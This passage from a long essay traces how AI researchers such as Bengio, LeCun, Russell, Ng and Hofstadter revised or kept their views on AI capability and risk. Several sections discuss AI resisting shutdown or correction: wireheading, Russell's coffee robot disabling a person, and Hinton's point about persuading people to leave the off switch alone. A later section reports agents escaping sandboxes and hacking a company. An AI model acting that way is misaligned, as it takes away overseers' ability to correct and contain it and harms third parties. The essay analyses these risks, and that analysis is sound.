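He also worried about how easily a person could repurpose a model. The abilities that let a model summarise a report also let it write disinformation, and often only the instructions need to change. If that isn't enough, a small amount of further training may be. A free program called Auto-GPT turned a chatbot into an agent, a system that takes actions on its own. The user typed in a goal, and Auto-GPT had the model break it into smaller goals and pursue them on the internet. Auto-GPT often failed, but it showed that someone could build an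 agent without training a new model. AI agents have since become far more capable. Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that he had expected this progress and that it had been exponential.

His remaining worry was loss of control, which he set out in May 2023 in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could act in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. His argument has five steps:

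1. Brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine.
2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would surpass people, because it could read far more and, as Hinton had argued, its copies could pool what they learned.
3. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligent system that acts on goals of its own.
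4. Such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals reliably included the well-being of humanity.
5. Nobody knows how to guarantee that, so someone could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as the principles of superintelligence are known.

Bengio acknowledges that his argument shows only that a rogue AI could exist, so he describes several ways one might appear. The simplest is that somebody builds it on purpose. A few people in any generation want to kill on a huge scale, but a lack of means has limited them. A nuclear bomb takes a great deal of money and expertise and destroys one city or region, whereas a rogue AI built from a published recipe might take much less of both and do much more damage.

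A rogue AI could also appear by accident. A military or a company might give its systems more independence to beat a rival, and the systems might then adopt harmful subgoals. Bengio is particularly interested in wireheading, a term from experiments in which an animal could press a lever to send a pleasurable current into its brain, and kept pressing until it starved. An AI system that learned to control its reward signal might similarly care most about keeping that control, and people who tried to correct it would be in the way. He compares this with a company that is meant to provide useful things but is judged by its profit. The company may find it easier to raise profits by lobbying for favorable laws than by making anything better.

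Deliberate misuse is the easiest of these routes to defend, because it requires no theory of what a machine would want. It does require the attacker's AI to overcome everyone else's defences. By the time one person could run a superhuman system, governments and companies might have many such systems of their own, and these could find and stop the attack. The FAQ contains a formula that shows how much depends on this. Bengio approximates the risk of catastrophe as

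P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

A is the arrival of superhuman AI. B is its deliberate use to cause a catastrophe, and C is a catastrophic goal that the AI develops without anyone intending it. D is the ability of existing defences to protect people. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. Suppose A has a probability of 50%, and B and C 10% each. The risk is then about 1% if the defences work nine times in ten, and nearly 5% if they work half the time.

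Someone who expects defenders to have good AI would choose a high value for D. Bengio has some sympathy with this view, and told Obsolete that democracies should build defensive AI against cyberattacks. But defence may be harder than attack in some fields. For example, an attacker has to release an engineered virus only once, while defenders have to get a vaccine to billions of people.

In the May essay, Bengio wrote that a ban on autonomous AI systems more capable than, say, GPT-4 would be a good start. He thought the safest AI would have no goals and would only try to understand the world, an idea he later pursued at his nonprofit, LawZero. He rejected the suggestion that governments should watch every citizen to prevent anyone from building a rogue AI, because he expected such a government to care more about keeping power than about safety.

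### The "lost" headline

On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Pringle, covering the interview for Fortune, quoted him as saying "You could say I feel lost". In the August essay, Bengio says he never made the headline statement, to the BBC or to anyone else. The quote he gives instead begins "It is challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside". He says he meant that he was changing his mind about whether his work matched his values.

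Pringle's quotation starts with the same sentence about emotional difficulty, so both versions seem to come from the same answer. Bengio may have been rejecting only the claim that he felt lost *over his life's work*. The headline suggested he had concluded that his career was a mistake, whereas Bengio says he was still asking whether the work was beneficial or dangerous, given how society is organised.

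### How his account has changed since

In the August 2023 essay, Bengio says that his concern "gradually grew during the winter and spring 2023". In October 2026, the newsletter Transformer published his open letter to researchers at AI companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which describes a much quicker change. He writes that he had fallen "into the trap of motivated reasoning", telling himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would deal with them in time. When ChatGPT came out, "the cognitive dissonance became too much". He writes that he felt he had no choice and decided to devote his life to reducing the risks.

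His statements from 2023 fit the slower version better. He signed the pause letter four months after ChatGPT's release, worried mostly about misuse, and in his post about it he called himself "fundamentally optimistic" about technology. In June he was still hoping that somebody would talk him out of his fears. When he spoke to TIME in late August, he only intended to start moving his research towards technical safety work. TIME also reported that his reaction to ChatGPT had been "visceral", though he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He may well have had a strong feeling at the start and changed his opinions slowly afterwards. The letter describes that feeling but omits most of the months in which his opinions changed.

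In his TED talk of April 2025, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, Bengio describes a day in January 2023 when his grandson Clarence was playing with old toys while he played with ChatGPT. He says he realised at some point that AI was advancing faster than he had anticipated. The timing matches the essay, in which he grew impressed within a month or two of ChatGPT's release. But the talk, too, makes a change that took until at least the spring look as if it happened in a day.

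His explanation for his change of mind has also shifted. In 2023 he mostly described it as a response to evidence. He told Obsolete that the reasoning was like "one plus one equals two". Russell's book had shown him that safety was hard, and the new systems showed him that there might be little time. By 2026 he gave emotion the larger role. He told Goldman that "motivated cognition" had shaped his attitude to his research until it "exploded in my face" when he thought about his children's future. He told Wiblin that reason alone is usually too weak to overcome an emotion that pushes someone the wrong way, and in his case love for his children overcame the wish to feel good about his work.

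Bengio had given parts of this explanation in 2023. On The New Yorker Radio Hour that year, he mentioned the comfort of believing that one's work is good for humanity, and his August essay includes both his grandson and his habit of "somehow looking the other way". But in his 2023 accounts, he had sincerely believed that human-level AI was far off and then found that he was wrong. In 2026 he told Wiblin that he had been "hiding behind" that belief.

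It is hard to tell which description is more accurate. Most other AI researchers also expected human-level AI to be far off, but they had the same reason to want it to be, so their agreement doesn't settle the question. Some evidence suggests that Bengio was less closed to the argument than he now remembers. In a comment under a LessWrong post about the MIT Technology Review interview, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, Krueger wrote that he had discussed the issue with Bengio several times and that Bengio had "moved" on it. Krueger wrote this years before ChatGPT and wanted Bengio to move further, so he had no obvious reason to flatter him.

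The 2026 letter also has a different purpose from the 2023 essay. In the letter, Bengio asks company researchers whether they want to be part of a dangerous effort, and he invites them to see themselves in his story of a scientist who hid from the truth until he no longer could. In the essay, he tried to explain why sensible colleagues disagreed, and he stressed uncertainty and bias on both sides. Both accounts may be sincere, since people remember what is relevant to the point they are making.

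Dated documents are therefore more reliable than later interviews for establishing the order and speed of a change of mind. For Hinton, too, the Forward-Forward paper of December 2022 is better evidence of what he believed that month than his later statements about it. Recollections are more useful for learning what the person now thinks mattered, including private motives that documents would not show.

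Even a correct explanation of someone's motives is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. Wiblin pointed out to Bengio that critics also question the motives of people worried about AI, claiming that they have read too much science fiction or want their safety work to seem important. Bengio agreed that he still had to answer the arguments against precaution one by one, and that he might be wrong.

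## Yann LeCun and others whose views held

Yann LeCun published his main objections to large language models before ChatGPT came out, so his earlier views are easier to establish than Bengio's. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he used the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but LeCun believed that no text explains this, and he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, published that June, proposed building AI around a learned model of the physical world.

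In the 1980s LeCun developed the convolutional network, which later made modern image recognition possible. He then spent years promoting self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting missing parts of its data. Language models are the most successful example, but LeCun had little interest in language and had spent at least ten years trying to make the approach work on video. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he tells James Manyika of Google that he was surprised such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

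In January 2023 LeCun called ChatGPT "nothing revolutionary", though "well put together". Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative’*, also quotes him clarifying that he was correcting a public "perception", not criticising OpenAI. LeCun was right that the techniques were old. His employer, Meta, also had some reason to envy OpenAI, because the previous autumn it had withdrawn the demo of Galactica, its language model for science, after three days of bad answers.

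LeCun thought ChatGPT was useful for writing. In a tweet reproduced in Digital Trends' *The AI expert at Meta has some harsh criticism of ChatGPT*, he wrote that language models are fine as writing assistants but "not good as question answerers", and that human feedback only reduces their most frequent mistakes. In Cannes soon afterwards, he compared them to driver-assistance systems, which need a person's hands on the wheel, according to AI Business' *WAICF '23* (2023). In February he posted that they neither plan nor reason, and called them an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI.

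Most of this was a fair description of ChatGPT at the time. LeCun also claimed, more controversially, that more data and computation would not fix these faults, because the method itself caused them.

### Do errors accumulate?

LeCun presented his best-known argument for that claim in a talk at New York University in March 2023. A language model writes one token at a time and cannot take a token back. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, independently of the others, and an answer that has gone off course never recovers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

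P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 500-token answer has about a 0.7% chance of being correct. Better training could reduce the error rate, but halving it only allows answers to become about twice as long before their chance of being correct is just as low.

The arithmetic is correct, but neither assumption describes real models well. Errors are concentrated in a few difficult choices, because most tokens in an answer follow almost automatically from the ones before. If a 500-token answer depends on five such choices, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, it will be correct 95% of the time.

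Models can also recover from mistakes. Suppose each token after a mistake has a probability r of bringing the answer back on course. Over a long answer, the probability of being on course then settles at r / (e + r). With e still at 1% and r at 10%, it levels off at about 91% instead of continuing to fall as the answer gets longer.

Reasoning models have since shown this behaviour. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it had trained further by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. During training the model began to stop partway through a solution, write that it should re-evaluate its steps, and try another approach. OpenAI found that o1 did better on competition mathematics when it had more time to think. LeCun's formula predicts the opposite, because more thinking means more tokens and more chances to go wrong.

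In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun replies that a "pure" language model does not search, and that systems that do are no longer pure. He describes systems in which the language model produces many candidate answers and a separate network picks the best. If the checking is reliable, this removes most of the problem. Even at his 0.7% chance of a correct answer per attempt, a thousand attempts would include at least one correct answer 99.9% of the time. For longer answers, the system also has to check intermediate steps, or it would need an impractically large number of attempts.

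But this does not cover R1-Zero, which writes a single sequence of tokens as ChatGPT did. Its training used a checker, but it answers without one. If LeCun counts it as impure, his claim about language models no longer applies to the systems companies build from them.

LeCun's argument still has some force where work is hard to check. He points out that programs can be run and proofs verified, but most answers need a person to judge them. Companies pay experts to write example answers for training, but the experts cannot cover every question, and LeCun says a system that seemed "amazingly smart" can look stupid when someone words a question in an unfamiliar way.

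### Text and the physical world

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. In March 2024 he estimated that a large model learns from about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumed that the two optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, so the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much as the model.

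In later talks, LeCun lowered his estimate of the optic nerves' data rate to about 2 million bytes a second and used larger training sets for the models, which brought both totals to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A child still takes in that much in only four years, but the comparison no longer supports the claim that text is too small a source.

Counting bytes was a poor test. Most of the data a child sees is repetition, because each moment looks nearly the same as the one before. Children blind from birth get no visual data, yet they learn to reason and plan. Text is also much more concentrated, because people wrote it after seeing and handling things and working out what mattered. GPT-4, released 14 months after LeCun's remark about the table, could answer questions of that kind, though he had thought a model could not learn to do so from text.

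LeCun's argument that video is hard to predict is better. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, because there are only about 100,000 of them. The number of possible small colour images, 256 by 256 pixels, has more than 470,000 digits. A model that tries to predict the next frame of a video in full has to guess how every leaf on a tree will move, which the earlier frames don't determine.

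LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Its two main parts, trained together, are an encoder that turns each observation into a compact description and a predictor that works out the next description from the current one. The encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable, much as the law relating a gas's pressure to its temperature leaves out the position of each molecule. The main difficulty is that the encoder can learn to give every observation the same description, which makes prediction easy but useless, so researchers have to design the training to prevent this.

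LeCun calls the system a world model if the predictor also takes a proposed action as input. A machine could plan with it by predicting the results of many possible actions and choosing the one that ends closest to its goal. He said in April 2026 that current AI agents mostly act without being able to predict what their actions will do, and that this "might be dangerous" (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)).

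LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build world models. The Paris-based company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). It plans to sell its models to industry, according to Constantin's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026). LeCun tells people to distrust chief executives with an interest in "propping up the power of the products they sell". By that standard, his own claims also call for caution, since AMI Labs will be worth much more if language models reach a limit. But he held this view years before he founded the company.

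LeCun has also produced some evidence for his view. In October 2026 he and Randall Balestriero published a study claiming that a small model trained on suitable data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*). That would support his view of how machines should learn about physical things, but it has much less bearing on how far language models can go in subjects that people mostly conduct in writing, such as law, programming and mathematics.

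### The Riemann hypothesis and the car

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge said he guided the model through the proof until it "began to leave me in awe" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). A computer has formally checked the proof (Susplugas, 2026, *IA et Riemann, quand l’intuition humaine rejoint la puissance des machines*).

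When Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied sarcastically that he had just learned this, yet there were still no cars that could drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. He again made the comparison with a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours. According to a 2026 report in the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy, he added that robots could not come close to what an eight-year-old does without training. He also said that an AI that cannot drive is an odd sort of superintelligence. Imperatrice (2026) sets this remark beside Alexandr Wang's warning in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*. Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was close and that people might lose control of it.

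LeCun had a point about the word "superintelligence". If it means being better than people at everything, one theorem does not establish it. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within areas and conditions that their operators have approved. LeCun had been using the example of driving since at least his Cannes talk, so it was not a new test invented to avoid defeat.

The reply did not address his older claim about reasoning. In early 2023 he said that language models cannot reason, and in May 2026 he still told Axios that AI tools were "not very good at reasoning", according to Capacity. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes a very long series of correct steps. LeCun could answer that mathematics is the easy case because computers can check proofs, and that a skilled mathematician was directing the work, but neither point explains how a system that reasons badly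 could have found an argument that mathematicians had missed for 167 years.

LeCun's doubts about physical skill have held up reasonably well, but his doubts about abstract reasoning have not. Few people in 2022 would have predicted that a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis before a robot could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen as well as a child. That order is hard to reconcile with the expectation, which LeCun shared, that AI would understand the physical world first and build abstract thought on that understanding.

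### Why he calls existential risk "preposterous"

LeCun's case against existential risk does not depend on his view of language models. He agrees that machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain. In *Learning Abstractions*, he expects them to work like a staff of research assistants who are smarter than their employer, and says that "we will still be their boss".

LeCun gave his main reason for doubting that AI would seize power in a 2019 *Scientific American* article with neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that intelligence does not produce the drive to dominate, which evolved in social animals that compete for rank, so a machine would want power only if somebody built that wish into it. In June 2023 LeCun told a press event in Paris that the fear of a takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", Taylor reports.

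Stuart Russell answered the 2019 article in a discussion on Facebook. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If the coffee is worth 1 and there is a probability p that a person will switch the robot off on the way, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it first disables them. Disabling the person is better for the robot however small p is, which is a simple case of Hinton's point about subgoals.

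LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would build such a robot without safeguards. He is right about this example, because if engineers subtract a penalty c for harming someone, the robot leaves the person alone whenever c is larger than p. As in his dispute with Hinton, the open question is whether engineers can do the same for a very capable machine, since they would have to anticipate every kind of harm. LeCun compares the task to writing laws, which people have done for thousands of years, correcting the laws when they fail. Russell and Bengio doubt that people would be able to make corrections if the machine were much smarter than them and had reasons to stop them.

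LeCun also expects engineers to abandon or change unsafe designs. He said in Paris that AI would still run in a data centre "with an off switch", and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". When people asked how human-level AI could be made safe, he replied that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because turbojets did not exist yet, and that engineers later made them extremely reliable.

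The turbojet comparison leaves out that engineers learned from failures, and a failed engine could not stop them from examining it. Hinton argues that an off switch may not work because a more intelligent system could persuade people not to use it. Bengio's answer to "you just don't build it" is that "you" includes every company in a race and anyone who wants to cause harm. LeCun has argued that good AI systems would defeat a malicious person's system. That is a serious reply, equivalent to choosing a high value for the defences in Bengio's formula, but it is a prediction about who will have the better technology.

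LeCun and Bengio took opposite sides at the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, spoke for the motion, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won, because the rules give victory to the side that gains support.

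A three-point shift is weak evidence about the strength of the arguments, and nearly two-thirds of the audience still agreed with Bengio. The vote also obscured part of the disagreement, because people could interpret "threat" differently. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could reasonably call that a threat, as they would a 1% chance of a plane crashing, while someone else could vote against the motion because they thought catastrophe was unlikely.

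By October 2026 LeCun was the only one of the three pioneers who was not deeply worried. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the article's text, "zero concerns" refers to a series of incidents involving rogue AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

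He may well be right about the sandboxes, but his explanation is close to what Russell warned about. Agents that break into another company's systems while doing what they were asked have caused harm without any wish to dominate. The incident is also hard to reconcile with his view that language models cannot plan, since hacking a company takes a series of steps that depend on one another.

### Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell

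Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team and taught machine learning to millions of people online, also stayed unconvinced. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In April 2023 he and LeCun argued against the pause letter in an online discussion. Two months later he said publicly that he did not see how AI could cause extinction, and asked to talk to people who did. He discussed it with Hinton and Bengio but did not change his mind.

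Ng then tried an experiment, which he described in his newsletter in December 2023. He gave GPT-4 a function that would supposedly start a nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions, and told it that people were the main cause of emissions. He tried many versions of the request, and GPT-4 never used the function, instead suggesting things like a publicity campaign. This is fair evidence against the crudest version of the fear, in which a machine takes an instruction literally and kills everyone. It is weaker evidence of how a more capable system would pursue a long task, or how a system would respond to someone more determined to get a bad result.

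Ng also suspected that large companies were exaggerating the danger to win regulation that would hurt smaller competitors. Hinton replied that his own case did not fit that theory, because he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. Some companies may have had that motive, but it cannot explain Hinton's or Bengio's alarm.

Michael Jordan, a machine learning pioneer at Berkeley, is another sceptic. He told a French newspaper that superintelligence was "a science-fiction term" (Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). In 2019, he had warned that the phrase "artificial intelligence" would lead to hysteria.

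Russell's views also held, and he had been worried all along. In the first edition of their textbook, published in 1995, he and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI research succeeded. By the time ChatGPT appeared, he had written a book about the problem, *Human Compatible*, and was working on a solution. Like LeCun, he thought that language models were at most one part of what human-level AI would require. He still thought that the world should prepare, because his argument did not depend on human-level AI being near. He wrote in the book that if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in 30 to 50 years, people would not wait until it landed to prepare.

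As a remedy, he proposes building machines that are unsure what people want. Suppose a robot's plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner. If the robot goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 2. If it lets the owner switch it off when the plan is bad, the expected value is 5, because the bad outcome becomes 0. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain about what its owner wants, or if the owner often makes the wrong choice. Nobody has yet shown how to build a large neural network that reliably behaves this way.

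ChatGPT had little effect on Stuart Russell's or Yann LeCun's opinion about the danger of advanced AI, because neither opinion depended on when it would arrive. Russell already thought it would be dangerous, and LeCun thought engineers would make it safe. Researchers like Yoshua Bengio, who had been calm because they thought advanced AI was far off, had the most reason to change their minds.

### What would count against LeCun

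LeCun said at Brown that, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path towards human-level AI, by which he means a system with all the capabilities of humans. A system that matched people in every capability before April 2031 would prove him wrong about the date.

Whether the system proved him wrong about the method would also depend on how engineers had built it. His main claim would fail if a language model, extended to images and video but still trained to predict tokens, learned to drive in an unfamiliar city after 20 hours of practice, but the same achievement would vindicate him if the system relied on a JEPA-style world model. Cases in between would leave plenty of room for argument, because companies keep adding parts to language models and LeCun can say that the result is no longer a language model.

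It is harder to say what would count as evidence against LeCun's views on safety. He blames the agents' misbehaviour on bad engineering, which one can say about any accident. A fair test would need agreement in advance on what good engineering is. If an agent broke out of a sandbox that independent security experts had approved, LeCun could not blame a leaky sandbox. If a company found that its system was unsafe and released it anyway because a rival was about to release its own, he could not say that people just don't build unsafe machines.

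## Douglas Hofstadter's reversal on machine intelligence

In June 2022, the month LeCun published his position paper, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also argued in print that language models lacked something essential. A year later he said that some of his core beliefs about the world were collapsing. Hofstadter is a professor at Indiana University, best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a Pulitzer Prize-winning book about minds, machines and self-reference that drew many readers into AI research. Hinton and Bengio, who had spent their careers on neural networks, were startled by how fast the networks improved, whereas Hofstadter had never expected such simple systems to work at all.

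### Strange loops and meaning

Hofstadter took his main idea from the logician Kurt Gödel. In the 1910s Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to build mathematics on a formal system whose rules banned self-reference, because it leads to paradoxes. Gödel got round the ban by giving every formula in the system a number. Some statements about numbers could then also serve as statements about formulas, and he constructed one that amounts to "I am not provable in this system". If the system proves only true statements, this one is true and the system cannot prove it.

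Hofstadter thinks a self arises in a similar way. A brain is a collection of molecules at one level, but at another its activity stands for things in the world and comes to stand for the person whose brain it is. He calls this a "strange loop", an idea he developed further in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007).

Hofstadter also explained his test for meaning to Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview from mid-2023. In the 1960s he wrote a program that strung random words together into grammatical sentences, and he wondered what his own sentences had that the program's lacked. He decided that symbols have meaning when they systematically track something in the world, which the program's words did not.

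Hofstadter had always believed that machines could in principle think, because a brain is a physical object. But he expected a thinking machine to need roughly the complexity of a brain. In a 2002 essay he wrote that he did not expect full human intelligence to come from "something far simpler, architecturally speaking, than a human brain".

### Google Translate and the nonsense questions

In January 2018 Hofstadter published *The Shallowness of Google Translate* in *The Atlantic*. One of his test passages, reproduced in *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018), describes a couple who own everything in pairs, including "his car and her car". In French the word for "his" or "her" depends on the gender of the thing owned, so *sa voiture* can mean either. Google Translate wrote *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which loses the point of the remark. A person who had pictured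 the couple would have noticed the problem and added a word or two to say whose car was whose. Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation* quotes him as saying that he translates by letting the ideas in a passage call up related ideas, and only then looking for words in the other language.

The examples were fair, but they showed less than he wanted. A sinologist writing in Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* complained that Hofstadter was holding the program to the high standard of his own translations. The blog post *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) accepted much of his criticism of the translations but still argued that he was badly wrong about AI.

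In 2022, Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender tested GPT-3 with absurd questions. He described the results in an article for *The Economist*, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. According to GPT-3's answers, fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, a violin breaks into four parts if someone drops a jelly bean on it, and Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time on 13 October 2017. Its answer to why President Obama did not have a prime number of friends was "because he is not a prime number".

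Hofstadter called GPT-3's answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that the model had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about. He concluded that there were no concepts behind its prose, only a huge amount of absorbed text. He said a network that could also see, hear and act might one day recognise an absurd question. He thought it still would not be conscious, because a conscious system has to know itself as well as people know themselves. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to that.

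*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, soon challenged the test. Its author told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense, and flipped a coin before each question to decide whether to ask a real one or one of Hofstadter's. GPT-3 reliably told them apart on the first and only attempt. So GPT-3 could detect the absurdity, at least when told to expect it, but by default it went along with the question.

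One commenter on the post defended Hofstadter on the grounds that expecting nonsense makes it easier to spot. To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense, someone who expects one question in 10,000 to be nonsense needs evidence that is about 40,000 times likelier if the question is nonsense than if it is sensible. Someone who expects a third of the questions to be nonsense needs evidence that is only eight times likelier. Crude clues, such as a politician and a prime number in the same sentence, might be enough for the second person but not the first. The numbers were guesses, but the hint had clearly made the task much easier. Another commenter found that GPT-3 also said "yo be real" to a sensible question about the great-grandparents of President Warren Harding, although other settings gave better results.

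ChatGPT largely settled the argument about these questions. Soon after its release, a commenter reported that it dealt with all of them without a hint. Models went on accepting other kinds of nonsense for years. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted the nonsense prompts in one benchmark at least half the time until the second half of 2025. Anthropic's models then began to object to more than 70% of them, and later to more than 90%. The benchmark's developer, petergpt, reported in *BullshitBench* in May 2026 that the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted the nonsense in 27 of 55 questions and clearly objected in only eight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that models trained to reason at length also fail on questions that have no answer. GPT-5.5 is far better than GPT-3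 at almost everything else, so accepting absurd premises is a poor measure of whether a model has any concepts.

### What he told Amy Jo Kim

By the time he spoke to Kim, a game designer whose husband had helped shape *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter had stopped claiming that nothing lay behind the words. He learned to program around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program, and he came to think of AI as the art of making rigid machines behave fluidly. He expected that producing anything even remotely like a human mind would take hundreds of years. Then machines beat the world champion at chess and the best players at Go, translated between languages, answered hard questions and wrote poetry. He said this accelerating progress had "completely caught me off guard".

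Most of that list does not explain why he changed his mind between 2022 and 2023. He had already mentioned Go, translation and fluent prose in his article in *The Economist*, and had still been unimpressed by what lay behind them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were new. He told Kim that they still produced nonsense, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (n = 1 gives 4), but that this was becoming rarer and most of what they wrote was coherent and sensible. That July he told David Brooks of the *New York Times* that AI could now reliably find the essence of a situation by analogy, as people do when they recognise a case of sour grapes, and that it could not do so two years earlier. Hofstadter had spent decades arguing that this ability is the core of intelligence.

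He then applied his old test, which holds that words have meaning if they consistently track the world. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies "some degree of consciousness". He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the systems were.

The first step is the easiest to defend, though linguists still argue over whether a system that has learned only from text can connect words to the world. The last step is the weakest. A year earlier, Hofstadter had said that even a system with flexible concepts would not be conscious until it knew itself, but he gave Kim no evidence that GPT-4 did. He said only that it felt to him as if something there might merit the word "I".

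Hofstadter's fear also differed from Hinton's. He thought AI could conceivably destroy humanity, but he dwelt more on people becoming insignificant beside something they could understand no better than cockroaches understand people. He said he thought about this every day and that it depressed him more than anything had for a very long time. Asked when it might happen, he replied that part of him said five years, part said 20, and part had no idea. He had also watched an interview in which Hinton spoke of regretting his life's work, so his alarm was not entirely independent of Hinton's.

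### Why one-way processing surprised him

Hofstadter told Kim he was "completely surprised" that deep thinking could come from large language models, because they are feed-forward networks, in which signals travel from the first layer to the last and never back. It made no sense to him, he said, but "that just shows that I'm naive".

Hofstadter's surprise follows from his theory. A strange loop requires that a system's high-level picture of itself can affect the lower-level activity that produced it. Brains have many connections from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. In a feed-forward network, the last layer cannot influence the first, so it seems that no loop can form.

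His description leaves out a loop outside the network. The model adds each token it produces to the text and processes it to produce the next one, so its output becomes its input. Each layer can also use what the layer below worked out for earlier tokens. But a conclusion that forms only in the last layer can reach the first layer only as a written token, which carries about 17 bits.

Much of the improvement that reasoning models such as o1 show on hard problems comes from feeding the text they generate back into the network. So Hofstadter's instinct that deep thought needs some kind of feedback was better than he supposed in 2023, although this loop is much cruder than the self he had in mind.

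The computer scientist Scott Aaronson does not count this feedback as self-reference. Aaronson (2026) points out in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that nobody had to build self-reference into the networks, their training or their hardware. Models can discuss themselves because they can discuss anything, just as a computer can run a program on its own code without a special part. He thinks the idea that conversational intelligence needs built-in self-reference is no longer tenable, and he admires Hofstadter for not inventing reasons why the new systems don't count.

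Hofstadter could answer, as Aaronson acknowledges, that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* never said engineers would have to build in the loop. Gödel found self-reference in a system whose designers had tried to keep it out, so a loop that appeared as a by-product would fit the book well. Aaronson doubts that anyone who had not grown up with the book would describe language models that way. The defence is hard to test unless someone finds such a loop inside a model and shows that it contributes to what the model does.

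Hofstadter also concluded that the human mind may be less complex than he had imagined, but this doesn't follow. A language model's design is simple, but training fills it with hundreds of billions of numbers, and researchers understand only a small part of what those numbers do. GPT-4 was evidence that a simple design and training rule can produce impressive thinking. The trained model may still be extremely complicated, and so may a brain.

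### Already terrified in 2014

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), Melanie Mitchell, who wrote her doctoral thesis on analogy under Hofstadter, describes a meeting at Google in May 2014. About 20 engineers had come to hear Hofstadter, several of them drawn to the field by his writing. He told them, "I am terrified. Terrified."

The engineers were baffled, and so was Mitchell until she interviewed Hofstadter afterwards. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, which IBM's Deep Blue disproved in 1997. A music program called EMI had upset him more. At the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play a mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI, and many of the teaching staff mistook EMI's for the real Chopin. Mitchell concluded that he was less afraid of malicious machines than of finding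 that creativity and feeling were a "bag of tricks", easy to mechanise.

The LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* notes that he had been saying such things in private since at least 2014, while energetically criticising GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public. Quartz's *Q&A* with him at age 72 had a headline about why AI is "far from intelligent". A reader who knew only his earlier public criticism would have thought the 2023 interview was a complete reversal.

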